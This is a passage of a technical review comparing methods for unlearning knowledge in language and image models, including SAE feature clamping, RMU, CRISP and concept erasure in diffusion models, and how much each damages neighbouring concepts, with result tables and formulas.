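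Farrell and colleagues also clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once in Gemma-2-2B, because one feature covers only some of the questions. They compared the results with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes the weights of three layers to change the model's activations on dangerous text and preserve them on Wikipedia text. At similar levels of unlearning, clamping harmed the model's answers to multiple-choice questions on unrelated subjects more than RMU did, but harmed its predictions of web text less. They conclude that the side effects of clamping are similar to RMU's or larger.

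RMU is also an imperfect standard. After RMU, Gemma-2B answered "A" to 62% of the questions, compared with 25% before. A low WMDP score can therefore come partly from damage to how the model answers, and does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

Karvonen and colleagues based SAEBench's unlearning score on this procedure. An SAE scores well if accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology but not on unrelated subjects. They could use only one of the existing test sets, because Gemma-2-2B did too badly on the others to have much knowledge to remove. They also point out that strongly changing a few features can alter a model's behaviour even when many other features also represent the concept. A good unlearning score therefore doesn't show that the clamped features contain all of the knowledge.

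### Why negative values can disturb neighbours

A feature's activation is never naturally negative, so clamping it to −20 usually moves the model's activation to a point it never reaches in normal use. As with strong amplification, later layers may then lose the target concept, and they may also process other concepts that use nearby directions incorrectly.

A negative clamp also moves the model almost as far when a feature is weakly active as when it is strongly active. Suppose the evolution feature has an activation of 10 on a dangerous passage and 1 on a harmless passage about adaptation. The table shows how far each intervention moves the model along the feature's direction.

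| Intervention | Dangerous passage | Harmless passage | Harmless push as a share of the dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | −10 | −1 | 10% |
| Multiply by −2 | −30 | −3 | 10% |
| Clamp to −20 | −30 | −21 | 70% |
| Clamp to −300 | −310 | −301 | 97% |

If the readout of a neighbouring concept has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.25 with the feature, zeroing the feature lowers the readout by 0.25 on the harmless passage, and clamping the feature to −20 lowers it by about 5.3. Intervening only when the feature fires protects text about tax law, but gives little protection to harmless text on which the feature fires weakly.

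Farrell and colleagues found that clamping features to a fixed value gave similar unlearning to multiplying them, with fewer side effects, especially when they changed several features at once. By the arithmetic above, multiplying should have affected neighbours less. One possible reason for the difference is that multiplying changes the activations by very large amounts on tokens where several features are strongly active.

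They also tested whether the direction of the push matters. Whenever a chosen biology feature fired, they left it alone and clamped a random feature instead. In Gemma-2-2B this removed much less knowledge and did more damage to performance on web text, so the original directions mattered. In Gemma-2B the random directions worked just as well, so the SAE may have mainly detected biology text, and any large push would have spoiled the answer. In that case, the neighbouring concepts most at risk are those that also activate the chosen features, even if their directions are at right angles to the target's.

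### Clamping less often

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried to reduce side effects by clamping features on fewer tokens. They discarded features that fired on more than about 0.01% of a harmless biology comparison text and ignored very weak activations.

One version clamped five biology features to −300 when they fired. The other monitored ten biology features and, when any of them exceeded 0.05, instead clamped a separate feature, labelled as being about refusal, to −500. The table shows accuracy for the base version of Gemma-2-2B. The unrelated subjects are US history, geography, human ageing and computer science.

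| Version | Dangerous biology | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Five biology features clamped to −300 | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal feature clamped to −500 | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Khoriaty and colleagues describe their approach as having fewer side effects than RMU, but these figures show the reverse. The refusal method comes first only on a combined score:

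$$\text{alignment} = R_{\text{good}}\,(1 - R_{\text{bad}})$$

Each $R$ is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that remains, on the unrelated subjects and on dangerous biology respectively. The refusal method scores 0.82 and RMU scores 0.81, because the refusal method's greater loss of accuracy on dangerous biology slightly outweighs its greater loss on the unrelated subjects.

It is odd that the refusal method worked, because clamping a refusal feature to a negative value should, if anything, make refusals rarer. The concept of refusal therefore doesn't explain why the model stopped answering correctly. In a small test with adversarial prompts, both the clamped model and the RMU model produced gibberish. The most likely explanation is that a push of 500 disrupts the model on any text that triggers it. If so, a harmless biology question that triggers the clamp would probably get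 gibberish too.

### Suppression that lasts

Clamping leaves the model's weights as they were, so anyone who has the weights can switch it off. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, used SAE features to guide fine-tuning instead, which makes the suppression permanent. They compared research abstracts on expert-level virology with abstracts on general biology. They kept the features that fired on many more tokens of the virology text, then dropped those whose total activation there was not high enough relative to general biology:

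$$\rho_i = \frac{\sum_{\text{target}} f_i}{\sum_{\text{retain}} f_i + \epsilon} \;\geq\; \tau$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero and $\tau$ is the cut-off. Fine-tuning then lowered these features' activations on virology text, held the model's activations on general biology close to their original values, and tried to keep its writing fluent on related topics. This differs from clamping because the model can learn to treat the same feature differently in different contexts. The training also does not force any feature to a large negative value.

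The retain set included high-school and college biology. The table shows accuracy on it, on dangerous biology and on all the subjects in MMLU.

| Model | Version | Dangerous biology | School and college biology | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unmodified | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% |
| | RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% |
| | CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Unmodified | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% |
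| | RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| | CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% |

In Llama, RMU lowered scores by 9.1 points on harmless biology but by only 1.7 points on all subjects together. A test of unrelated subjects would have missed most of this damage, and may have made RMU look better than it was in the earlier comparisons with clamping. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their own comparison, where they trained RMU to preserve performance on Wikipedia text, which may have led the model to treat all biology as dangerous.

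CRISP did less damage than RMU to knowledge of harmless biology in both models. Its advantage was less clear for cybersecurity. In Llama, CRISP lowered accuracy on dangerous questions from 41.0% to 29.4%, while RMU lowered it to 33.7%. But accuracy on school and college computer science was 53% with CRISP and 55% with RMU.

Exam questions also miss some of the damage. Ashuach and colleagues had another model rate the fluency of the models' text on harmless topics such as genetics and on topics closer to the target, such as infection. On a scale from 0 to 2, Llama's score for biology fell from 1.24 to 0.56 with RMU and to 0.77 with CRISP, the better of the two methods.

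Some features that CRISP selected were not obviously about biology. In Gemma-2-2B, one was labelled as being about flowers but also fired on text about how viruses copy themselves. Another was labelled as being about financial crises but also fired on text about poisoning and terrorism. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that either the features are entangled or the labels are incomplete. They did not separately check whether the edited model had become worse at handling text about flowers or financial crises.

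### Features compared with neurons

These side effects are a reason to reject SAEs only if another method does better. One alternative is to suppress the model's own neurons, meaning the individual numbers in its activation vector. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared this with suppressing SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1. They used five labelled datasets, including news stories about world affairs, sports, business and science.

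Features overlapped less than neurons. For each of four parts of speech, the researchers listed the 80 neurons or features with the highest average activation. About 38% of the neurons appeared on all four lists, compared with only about 18% of the features in an SAE with roughly 16,000 features.

A shared feature can still be useful if it tends to take different values for different concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues exploit this with a method called Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP). For each activation, it estimates the probability that the target concept $c$ produced it, and reduces the activation by that proportion:

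$$f' = \bigl(1 - \pi(f)\bigr)\,f \qquad\qquad \pi(f) = \frac{p(f \mid c)}{\sum_m p(f \mid m)}$$

The sum runs over all concepts in the dataset. APP leaves an activation unchanged if it is more than 2.5 standard deviations from its average for the target. Suppose an activation of 5 is three times as likely on sports stories as on each of the other three topics. Then $\pi = 3/6$, and APP lowers the activation to 2.5. If the value is equally likely on all four topics, APP lowers it only to 3.75.

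To measure precision, the researchers subtracted the average fall in accuracy on the other concepts from the fall on the target concept. On the news stories, APP produced a difference of 35 percentage points with Gemma's neurons and 60 with features from an SAE with about 65,000 features. On a dataset of named people, places and other entities, the difference was 8 points with neurons and 51 with features. Across five datasets, four SAEs and two measures of precision, features were more precise than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. With AURA, another method of partial suppression, they were more precise in all 40. But when the researchers set the selected neurons or features to zero, features were more precise in only 19, so the advantage of SAEs depends on suppressing features only partially.

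This is good evidence that features are more precise than neurons, but neurons are a weak baseline. If concepts correspond to directions that run across many neurons, a direction computed from labelled examples would be a stronger one. The measure of precision also subtracts the neighbours' loss from the target's, so a difference of 60 points could mean that the target lost 65 and its neighbours 5, or that the target lost 95 and its neighbours 35.

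APP succeeds without pushing any feature below zero, which seems to conflict with the Gemma-2B result, where zeroing a feature failed. One likely reason is that APP adjusts every feature in the layer, while the Gemma-2B experiment changed only one. If a concept is spread across many features, reducing all of them slightly may remove more of it than zeroing one. The tasks also differ, since recognising a sports story is much easier than recalling a fact about biology.

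### Training features to separate the target from its neighbours

An SAE's training objective gives it little reason to isolate a narrow target. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, explain this with a simplified version of the reconstruction error. If the model's concepts are uncorrelated, the error is

$$\sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j)$$

where $E_j$ is the average squared size of concept $j$'s part of the activation, called its energy, and $C_j$ is the share of it that the SAE captures. They measured energy in a small Qwen model that had learned facts about fictional authors. The three main directions of the background activity had about 329 times as much energy as the three main directions that remained for the authors to be forgotten. At that ratio, capturing another 0.3% of the background reduces the error as much as capturing the whole target. The SAE is therefore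 likely to blend the target into broader features.

The SCALPEL method adds a contrastive loss to SAE training. The loss rewards the SAE for giving similar features to different rewordings of facts about one author, and different features to other text. A feature's score is its average activation on the target author divided by its average activation on background text. The five best features per author scored 1.9 on average in an ordinary SAE and 24.5 with SCALPEL. At those average scores, subtracting an ordinary feature would move activations on background text about 53% as far as activations on text about the target author, on average, compared with about 4% for a SCALPEL feature.

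The score measures how far the activations move, not how the output changes. But features with higher scores tended to remove more knowledge of the target for the same damage to knowledge of other authors. In three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, SCALPEL had a better trade-off than ordinary SAEs and was competitive with RMU. The retained authors are close neighbours of the target because they come from the same generator and share a style and question format. However, Zehavi and colleagues used the retained authors and general text as contrasts during training, so neighbours that were not included may be less protected.

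The clearest tests of close neighbours come from image models. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, compared their method, SAEParate, with SAeUron, the ordinary-SAE baseline from the SAEmnesia study. SAEParate uses labels to train the SAE to give each visual concept its own pattern of features. For each pair of concepts, they counted how many features a researcher would suppress for both. Many pairs of objects shared features in an ordinary SAE, and SAEParate reduced this overlap to zero in their main comparison. It also made the decoder directions for different concepts less similar.

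The table shows how much of the target each method removed from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and how often the model still produced the retained concepts correctly.

| Removed | Retained | SAeUron: removed / retained | SAEParate: removed / retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | Other objects | 78.8% / 95.5% | 95.2% / 95.9% |
| One object in one style | Same object in other styles | 63.0% / 75.8% | 94.1% / 91.7% |
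| One object in one style | Other objects in the same style | 63.0% / 17.0% | 94.1% / 93.5% |
| Golden retrievers | 13 other dog breeds | 75.0% / 33.1% | 100% / 77.2% |
| Five objects in succession | Other objects and styles | 99.1% / 5.0% | 82.8% / 87.7% |

SAeUron appears nearly harmless in the first row, where most of the retained objects have little in common with the target. When the neighbours are other dog breeds, it retains only a third of them. SAEParate does far better but still gets almost a quarter of the images of other breeds wrong. Kim and colleagues do not report the unmodified model's accuracy on these breeds, so suppression may not have caused all of the errors.

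Their results also show that stronger suppression does more harm to neighbouring concepts. When they removed objects in particular styles, changing SAEParate's multiplier from −1 to −11 raised the removal rate from 61.4% to 96.8%, but accuracy on images that shared only the target's object or only its style fell from 88.0% to 83.5%. Even successful suppression did not erase the concepts, since SAEParate's removal rate for objects fell from 94.9% to 49.7% under an attack that optimises the prompt.

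### What each study tried to protect

The studies report their side effects in similar terms, but measured them on very different neighbours.

| Study | Target | Comparison used to choose features | Retain set | How close it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues | Dangerous biology | Wikipedia text | US history, geography, computer science, human ageing, web text | Distant |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Dangerous biology | Wikipedia text | Unrelated MMLU subjects | Distant |
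| Khoriaty and colleagues | Dangerous biology | Harmless biology | US history, geography, computer science, human ageing | Mostly distant |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Dangerous biology | General biology | School and college biology, all MMLU subjects | Same field |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Dangerous cybersecurity | Harmless programming text | School and college computer science, all MMLU subjects | Same field |
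| Fereidouni and colleagues | One class of text or word | Other classes in the dataset | Other classes in the dataset | Siblings |
| Zehavi and colleagues | Chosen fictional authors | Other fictional authors, general text | Other fictional authors, general text | Siblings and distant text |
| Kim and colleagues | Objects, styles or both | Other objects and styles | Other objects, styles and dog breeds | From loosely related to siblings |

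Of the four studies that removed knowledge of dangerous biology, only the CRISP study reports a separate score for harmless biology. The others combine all the retained subjects into one figure, although these subjects include human ageing, which touches on biology, and Khoriaty and colleagues mention college biology in a footnote. The studies that clamped biology features to negative values therefore show that knowledge of history and geography mostly survived, but not whether ordinary knowledge of cells, genes and disease did.

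School and college biology exams also cover much more than the topics closest to dangerous virology, such as the immune system's response to viruses, which Ashuach and colleagues give as an example of harmless knowledge that unlearning can damage. CRISP's loss of 2.7 points in Llama could therefore be a small loss in every topic or a large loss in a few. If a tenth of the questions were about viruses and immunity, a loss of 27 points on those questions and none on the rest would lower the overall score by the same 2.7 points.

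## Whether the damage falls on the closest concepts

Several studies have tested whether unlearning harms the closest topics most by measuring damage at different distances from the removed concept or data. Unlearning in these studies changes a model's weights rather than acting on single features, so the numbers don't carry over directly. They are still relevant because few studies of features have measured how side effects vary with distance.

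### Erasing objects from image models

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from 79 everyday objects in 11 categories, such as "vehicle" and "furniture". It combines each object with sizes, colours and materials to make 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car". Erasing "car" should also remove "red car", because a red car is a car, but the model should still be able to draw a bus, a truck or a fork.

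They measured closeness in two ways. The first was similarity of meaning, measured as the cosine between the two prompts' vectors in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The second was the number of attributes one must add, remove or replace to turn one prompt into the other.

They then applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and had other models check whether each image contained the right concept. About 92% of images of the concepts to be preserved were correct before erasure, and 53–68% were correct afterwards, depending on the method. By both measures, concepts closer to the target lost more. For example, erasing "cup" lowered the score for "cup" from about 92% to 8–10% and the score for "wine glass" from 91% to 41–48%.

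The methods also missed many of the changes they should have made. After they erased "vehicle", the models still drew a vehicle for 92% to 95% of prompts that named a particular kind, such as a car, compared with 96% before. Erasing a concept could therefore harm its sibling concepts while barely affecting the narrower concepts it includes.

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) found a more local pattern of damage. The study used five groups of five concepts, including dogs, vehicles and musical instruments, and measured how close two concepts were by how often an image classifier confused them. The classifier listed "Clumber spaniel" among its top ten guesses for 315 of the 500 images the model generated for "English springer", but "Border collie" for only 39.

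Researchers erased one concept at a time, generated 500 images of every concept, and counted how often a classifier's top five guesses included the right one. Erasing "English springer" reduced its own score to zero and sharply lowered the scores of the other four dog breeds, while most of the other 20 concepts hardly changed. Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first, a difference that no symmetric measure of closeness, such as cosine similarity, can predict.

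Two exceptions were "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small structure that holds church bells), whose scores fell whichever concept Bui and colleagues erased, even "Taylor Swift" or "Van Gogh". The original model already drew these two badly, with scores of about 60% to 80%, compared with nearly 100% for most others. In a newer version of Stable Diffusion, the fragile concepts were "bell cote" and "projector". A concept that the model draws badly can therefore be damaged even if it is far from the target.

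The damage also depended on what replaced the target concept. These methods train the model to treat the target prompt as if it were another prompt, often an empty one. Replacing "English springer" with "Clumber spaniel" preserved the other concepts better than replacing it with "dog" or an empty prompt. A synonym did even less damage but left much of the target concept in place.

### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

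All these scores compare the edited model with the original. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, argue that this comparison can count changes against an unlearning method even when any real removal of the data would cause them. For example, a model trained on fewer photographs of couches will probably be worse at recognising couches. Dolgova and Stich therefore train a new model from scratch without the deleted data, and count only the differences between the unlearned model and this new one as damage.

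In their main experiment, they deleted half of the couch photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The model retrained without them still recognised 47.4% of the deleted couches, because it had learned from the remaining ones. A method that lowered this figure to zero would have removed too much.

The table shows accuracy after retraining and after three unlearning methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the deleted images. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed if the model had been trained without those images. Local teacher distillation, which Dolgova and Stich propose, trains a small model on the retained images most similar to the deleted ones and uses its predictions as new labels for the deleted images.

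| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9% | 99.7% | 49.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 32.0% |
| Local teacher distillation | 99.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on all retained images but by 33.1 points on retained couches. Influence unlearning lowered it by almost nothing on all retained images but by 25 points on retained couches. However, couches make up only about 0.5% of the retained images, so they account for only about an eighth of the extra errors after gradient ascent. The error rate was highest among couches, but most of the errors were on other images, more often those similar to the deleted ones.

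Dolgova and Stich derive this pattern for a simple case, linear regression with one deleted example $x_f$. Each step of gradient ascent moves the weights along $x_f$, so the prediction for another example $x_q$ moves in proportion to $\langle x_q, x_f \rangle$. Squaring the error squares this overlap. Compared with retraining, the extra error on $x_q$ is approximately

$$\langle x_q, x_f \rangle^2 \; c\, \sigma^2$$

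where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data, and $c$ depends on the deleted example and on how long the ascent runs, but not on $x_q$. If all examples have length 1, one with a cosine of 0.8 to the deleted example suffers 16 times as much extra error as one with a cosine of 0.2.

A researcher can give the deleted examples random labels while also training on the retained data. In an idealised setting, this can restore agreement with the retrained model on the retained training examples, but not on new examples that overlap with the deleted ones. Testing on the same retained data used for training can therefore hide damage. The same caution applies when SAE features guide the fine-tuning.

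### Separating adjacent from remote examples

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the retained data into an adjacent set, closely related to the target, and a remote set. In one test, a classifier sorted CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad categories, and the target was "aquarium fish". The adjacent set contained the four other kinds of fish, and the remote set contained the other 95 classes. Another test removed dogs from the category "mammals".

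A third experiment used a text classifier that had learned from biased data to label toxic comments about LGBTQ people as normal. Unlearning had to remove that error without changing how the classifier labelled harmless comments about the same people, which formed the adjacent set. The table shows accuracy on the training data for two existing methods, DELETE and SalUn, and for the two-stage method that Cheng and colleagues propose.

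| Target | Method | Target accuracy | Adjacent | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquarium fish | Unmodified | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| | DELETE | 0.0% | 3.6% | 98.4% |
| | SalUn | 3.2% | 52.3% | 86.4% |
| | Two-stage | 0.0% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| Dogs | Unmodified | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| | DELETE | 0.0% | 39.5% | 99.5% |
| | Two-stage | 0.0% | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| Toxic comments | Unmodified | 85.1% | 97.8% | 92.3% |
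| | SalUn | 13.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| | Two-stage | 12.0% | 88.9% | 92.7% |

DELETE left the classifier almost unable to recognise other fish. But its average accuracy over all 99 retained classes would still be about 94.5%, so a single score for the retain set would have hidden the loss.

These tests probably exaggerate how much of the damage falls on similar concepts. The classifier gave aquarium fish and other fish the same label, "fish", so the easiest way to get aquarium fish wrong was to stop using that label. The adjacent comments also shared the label "normal" with the toxic ones. A model that names each kind of fish separately might lose much less accuracy on the other fish.

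The two-stage method first raises the error on the target while holding the error on the remote set constant. It then repairs the adjacent set. If $g$ is the gradient of the adjacent error, the second stage changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\bigl(g - \mathrm{Proj}_V\, g\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $V$ contains the directions that would change the error on the target or on the remote set. Removing those directions leaves both errors unchanged to first order. Holding only the target's average error constant was not enough, because the model could get some of the target images right again and do worse on others. Cheng and colleagues therefore also constrain how the errors are distributed.

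The results show that much of the damage to neighbours is avoidable. But the method needs examples of the neighbours during training, so a researcher has to know in advance which ones to protect.

### Neighbouring facts in a language model

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, found the same relationship with distance in language models. After unlearning, the model's answers changed more on retained examples that were closer to the forgotten ones in its internal representations.

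They also tested 15 versions of unlearning on Llama3-8B, using questions about facts to forget and about neighbouring facts. Every version lowered the score on neighbouring facts by 6 to 26 points, while MMLU accuracy stayed within a point of its original 63.3%. A version of RULE, a reinforcement-learning method, caused the largest loss. It reduced the neighbour score from 87.6 to 61.4 and left MMLU accuracy at 63.3%.

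This contrast may overstate how local the damage was. The neighbour test compares the model's written answers with reference answers, while MMLU is multiple choice with four options. RULE trains the model to refuse questions about the target. If the refusals spread to neighbouring questions, the neighbour score would fall even if the model's knowledge were intact. The same version of RULE also lowered a measure of fluency on general instructions by about 9%, so some damage reached unrelated text.

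Xu and colleagues reduced the damage by showing the model the closest retained examples more often during training. This raised the neighbour score from 61.6 to 67.7 in one version of their method and from 65.3 to 71.1 in another, with almost no change in forgetting.

### Changing how entangled the model is

The results so far show that closer concepts are damaged more, but not that overlap inside the model causes this. Close concepts may also share labels, words or training texts, which could explain the damage instead. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to change the overlap while keeping the data and the unlearning method the same. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) comes closest to doing this.

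Six language models, each with 254 million parameters, were trained on the same English Wikipedia articles. The material to forget was the biology articles, which made up about 3.7% of the training tokens. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed the adjacent set, and the other articles formed the retain set.

To separate biology from the rest, they reserved a small part of each layer for it: one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. They then used a training method called Selective Gradient Masking, which treats articles in three ways:

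- Biology articles update only the reserved part.
- A random 10% of the other articles pass through the model with the reserved part switched off, so the model learns to handle them without it.
- The remaining articles update the whole model as usual.

Wybitul and colleagues applied this method to the six models for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, and used ordinary training before that. They used the reserved part only to control how separately each model represented biology, and did not delete it afterwards.

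To check that this worked, they averaged the final-layer activations over each article and compared the resulting vectors for biology and other subjects. More masking moved biology further from the rest on all three measures of separation. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the models fell into two clusters. The retain and adjacent sets also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology and the retain set did.

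They then applied three unlearning methods to all six models:

- Weighted gradient ascent raises the error on biology text while training on the retain set.
- Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values.
- RMU, the method used as a baseline for dangerous biology, disrupts the model's activations on biology text.

The models were compared at the same amount of forgetting, an increase of 0.4 in the average loss on biology text. If the loss is measured in nats, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about a third. The table shows how much smaller the side effects were in the most disentangled models than in the ordinary one.

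| Unlearning method | Increase in loss on retain set | Increase in loss on adjacent set |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times smaller | About 4 times smaller |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times smaller | Slightly smaller |
| RMU | About 4 times smaller | No clear difference |

The differences for weight divergence regularization are uncertain because the error ranges overlap. With RMU, the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most disentangled ones, which breaks the trend. RMU's side effects were very small in every model, which may be why no pattern appeared in the adjacent set.

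This is good evidence that the way a model organises its knowledge affects the damage, because neither the data nor the unlearning method can explain the differences. It is weaker evidence that overlapping representations are the specific cause. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties of the models. An obvious candidate is where the model stores its knowledge of biology, since the masking confines biology updates to a small set of weights. Gradient ascent might do less damage because it changes mostly those weights. The experiment also has only six models in two clusters, and the repeated runs varied only the unlearning.

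### Cases in which distant concepts suffered

Closeness does not explain all the damage. In Saha and colleagues' object test, no category has more than ten members, so the target shares its category with at most nine of the other 78 objects. If erasure had completely destroyed those nine and left the rest intact, the average score for preserved concepts would have fallen by about 11 points. It fell by 24 to 39 points, so most of the loss must have been outside the target's category.

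Some of the examples are hard to explain by closeness. After "large bed" was erased, the models had trouble drawing a red clock. When a prompt paired an erased object that had some attribute with a second object, the attribute appeared on the second object in 52% to 62% of images, compared with about 36% before erasure. After "couch" was erased, for instance, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

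The local pattern that Bui and colleagues found may partly reflect a lenient score, which counted a concept as preserved if it was among the classifier's top five predictions. Stricter scores showed weak effects on distant concepts too. Erasing several concepts at once did much more damage than erasing one. Erasing five unrelated classes, such as churches and French horns, with five earlier methods reduced the score for five other classes from 97.6% to between 49.5% and 79.9%. Bui and colleagues' own method, which chooses a suitable replacement for each erased concept, kept it at 95.6%.

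Methods that remove a concept more thoroughly also tend to do more damage to distant concepts. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 52% of images after gradient ascent, compared with 75% after UCE, which removes the target less completely.

### What carries over to features

There is good mathematical reason to expect feature interventions to damage neighbouring concepts too, because the damage grows with the overlap between two vectors in both the regression example and the first-order estimate for steering. Consistent with this, removing golden retrievers with an ordinary SAE harmed other dog breeds.

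In the regression example, the prediction stays the same for any input at right angles to the deleted example. But steering on every token can affect unrelated texts too, so distant damage is a greater risk. This may help explain the harm to Phi-3 Mini's arithmetic.

Similarity of meaning may be a less reliable guide to which concepts are damaged when a feature is changed, because absorption and hedging can link concepts that merely appear together. Fine-tuning can also search for a change to the weights that spares neighbouring concepts, as the two-stage method does, whereas a single decoder direction is fixed, so the success of that method does not show that suppressing one feature could be as precise.

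A researcher could test features directly on the six Wikipedia models by training the same kind of SAE on each, suppressing biology features until the loss on biology rises by the same amount in every model, and comparing the losses on medicine and geography. If the side effects were again about four times smaller in the most disentangled models, much of the damage from feature interventions would probably come from how the model itself is organised. If they hardly changed, the SAE's dictionary or the strength of the intervention would be a more likely cause.

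## Predicting side effects before intervening

If some property of a feature predicted its side effects, researchers could reject a troublesome feature without intervening on it. Duan looked for such properties in existing SAEs for GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 features from each.

### Forecasting from a feature's statistics

For every feature, Duan added the decoder direction once, at the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some were random, and some barely activated it. If $v_i$ is the change in the next-token scores on passage $i$, and $\bar{v}$ is the average change over $n$ passages, the two measures of clean steering are

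$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\cos(v_i, \bar{v})| \qquad\qquad \text{collateral per unit effect} = \frac{\text{average number of later features moved}}{\text{average } \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Stability is close to 1 if the feature changes the scores along the same line on every passage. A later feature counts as moved if its activation changes by more than 0.05.

The predictors need no steering, and most of them belong to four families:

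- Geometry covers the lengths of the feature's encoder row and decoder direction, the angle between them, and how crowded the decoder direction is.
- Activation statistics describe how often and how strongly the feature fires.
- Co-activation statistics describe which other features fire at the same time.
- The direct output footprint is the change in next-token scores if the decoder direction went straight to the model's final step, skipping the layers in between.

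Decoder crowding is the average overlap between a feature's direction and the $K$ directions closest to it:

$$\text{crowding}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \in \text{nearest } K} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

A push along a crowded direction should, by the first-order estimate, move more of the features that later layers compute. It tended to do so in GPT-2-small, where crowding had a rank correlation of 0.466 with the number of features moved. Crowding therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking.

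Duan also fitted linear models that combine several predictors and tested them on held-out features. The table shows how well each set of predictors ranked those features by how many later features each one moved.

| Predictors | GPT-2-small | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the feature fires | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| How strongly it fires | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
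| Geometry | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Direct output footprint | 0.06 | 0.59 | −0.04 | 0.51 |
| All except how strongly it fires | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Geometry predicted side effects well in GPT-2-small but was nearly useless in Pythia-70M, where its correlation was only 0.087. The output footprint showed the opposite pattern. One possible reason is that Pythia-70M has only six layers and the later features came from the last of them, so the effect of steering had little chance to change before it reached the output. A researcher therefore can't assume that crowding will predict side effects in a new model, and has to steer with a few hundred features to find out which predictors work.

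The Llama figures probably overstate how well geometry predicts side effects. The decoder directions in that SAE differ in length, so adding each direction once makes a larger intervention for some features than for others, and larger interventions affect more features. When the target was collateral per unit effect, the correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.27 for geometry and from 0.63 to 0.47 for the combined predictors.

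None of these numbers specifically measures effects on neighbouring concepts. The count is how many features move in a fixed panel of frequently active later features, regardless of how close they are in meaning to the target. If steering "dog" moved later features for "cat" and "tax law", each would add 1. Later features for "animal" and for "dog" itself would also count as collateral, even though amplifying "dog" ought to move them. Narrow neighbours such as "poodle" may fire too rarely to be in the panel, and so never count.

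### Screening features with the forecast

To test whether the forecast is useful in practice, Duan used it to pick 25 to 32 features per model that should steer cleanly and an equal number that should not. The features had similar predicted effects on the output, and Duan tested them on new passages. The forecast used geometry alone for GPT-2-small and the combined predictors for the other three models.

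| Model | Stability (clean / messy) | Collateral per unit effect (clean / messy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

The difference in collateral was clearest in Llama. Clean features moved roughly 2.7 of the panel's 1,024 features, about a quarter fewer than the 3.6 moved by the other group, and the two groups changed the output by almost the same amount. Stability was low in both groups, which fits the earlier finding that a feature's effects often change from prompt to prompt.

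In Gemma, collateral differed by only 4% between the two groups, which also differed slightly in effect size. The features predicted to be clean did no better than randomly chosen ones, which scored 0.434, so the forecast was useful for ruling out some features but not for finding especially good ones.

The benefit may also disappear under more realistic conditions. In GPT-2-small, the difference in collateral was no longer significant when the steering strength was doubled. In Llama, predictions were still good with an SAE four times as wide, but the screened groups no longer differed significantly on either main measure when the forecast used the combined predictors. Most of the experiments described earlier used much stronger steering than these, at every token.

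### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

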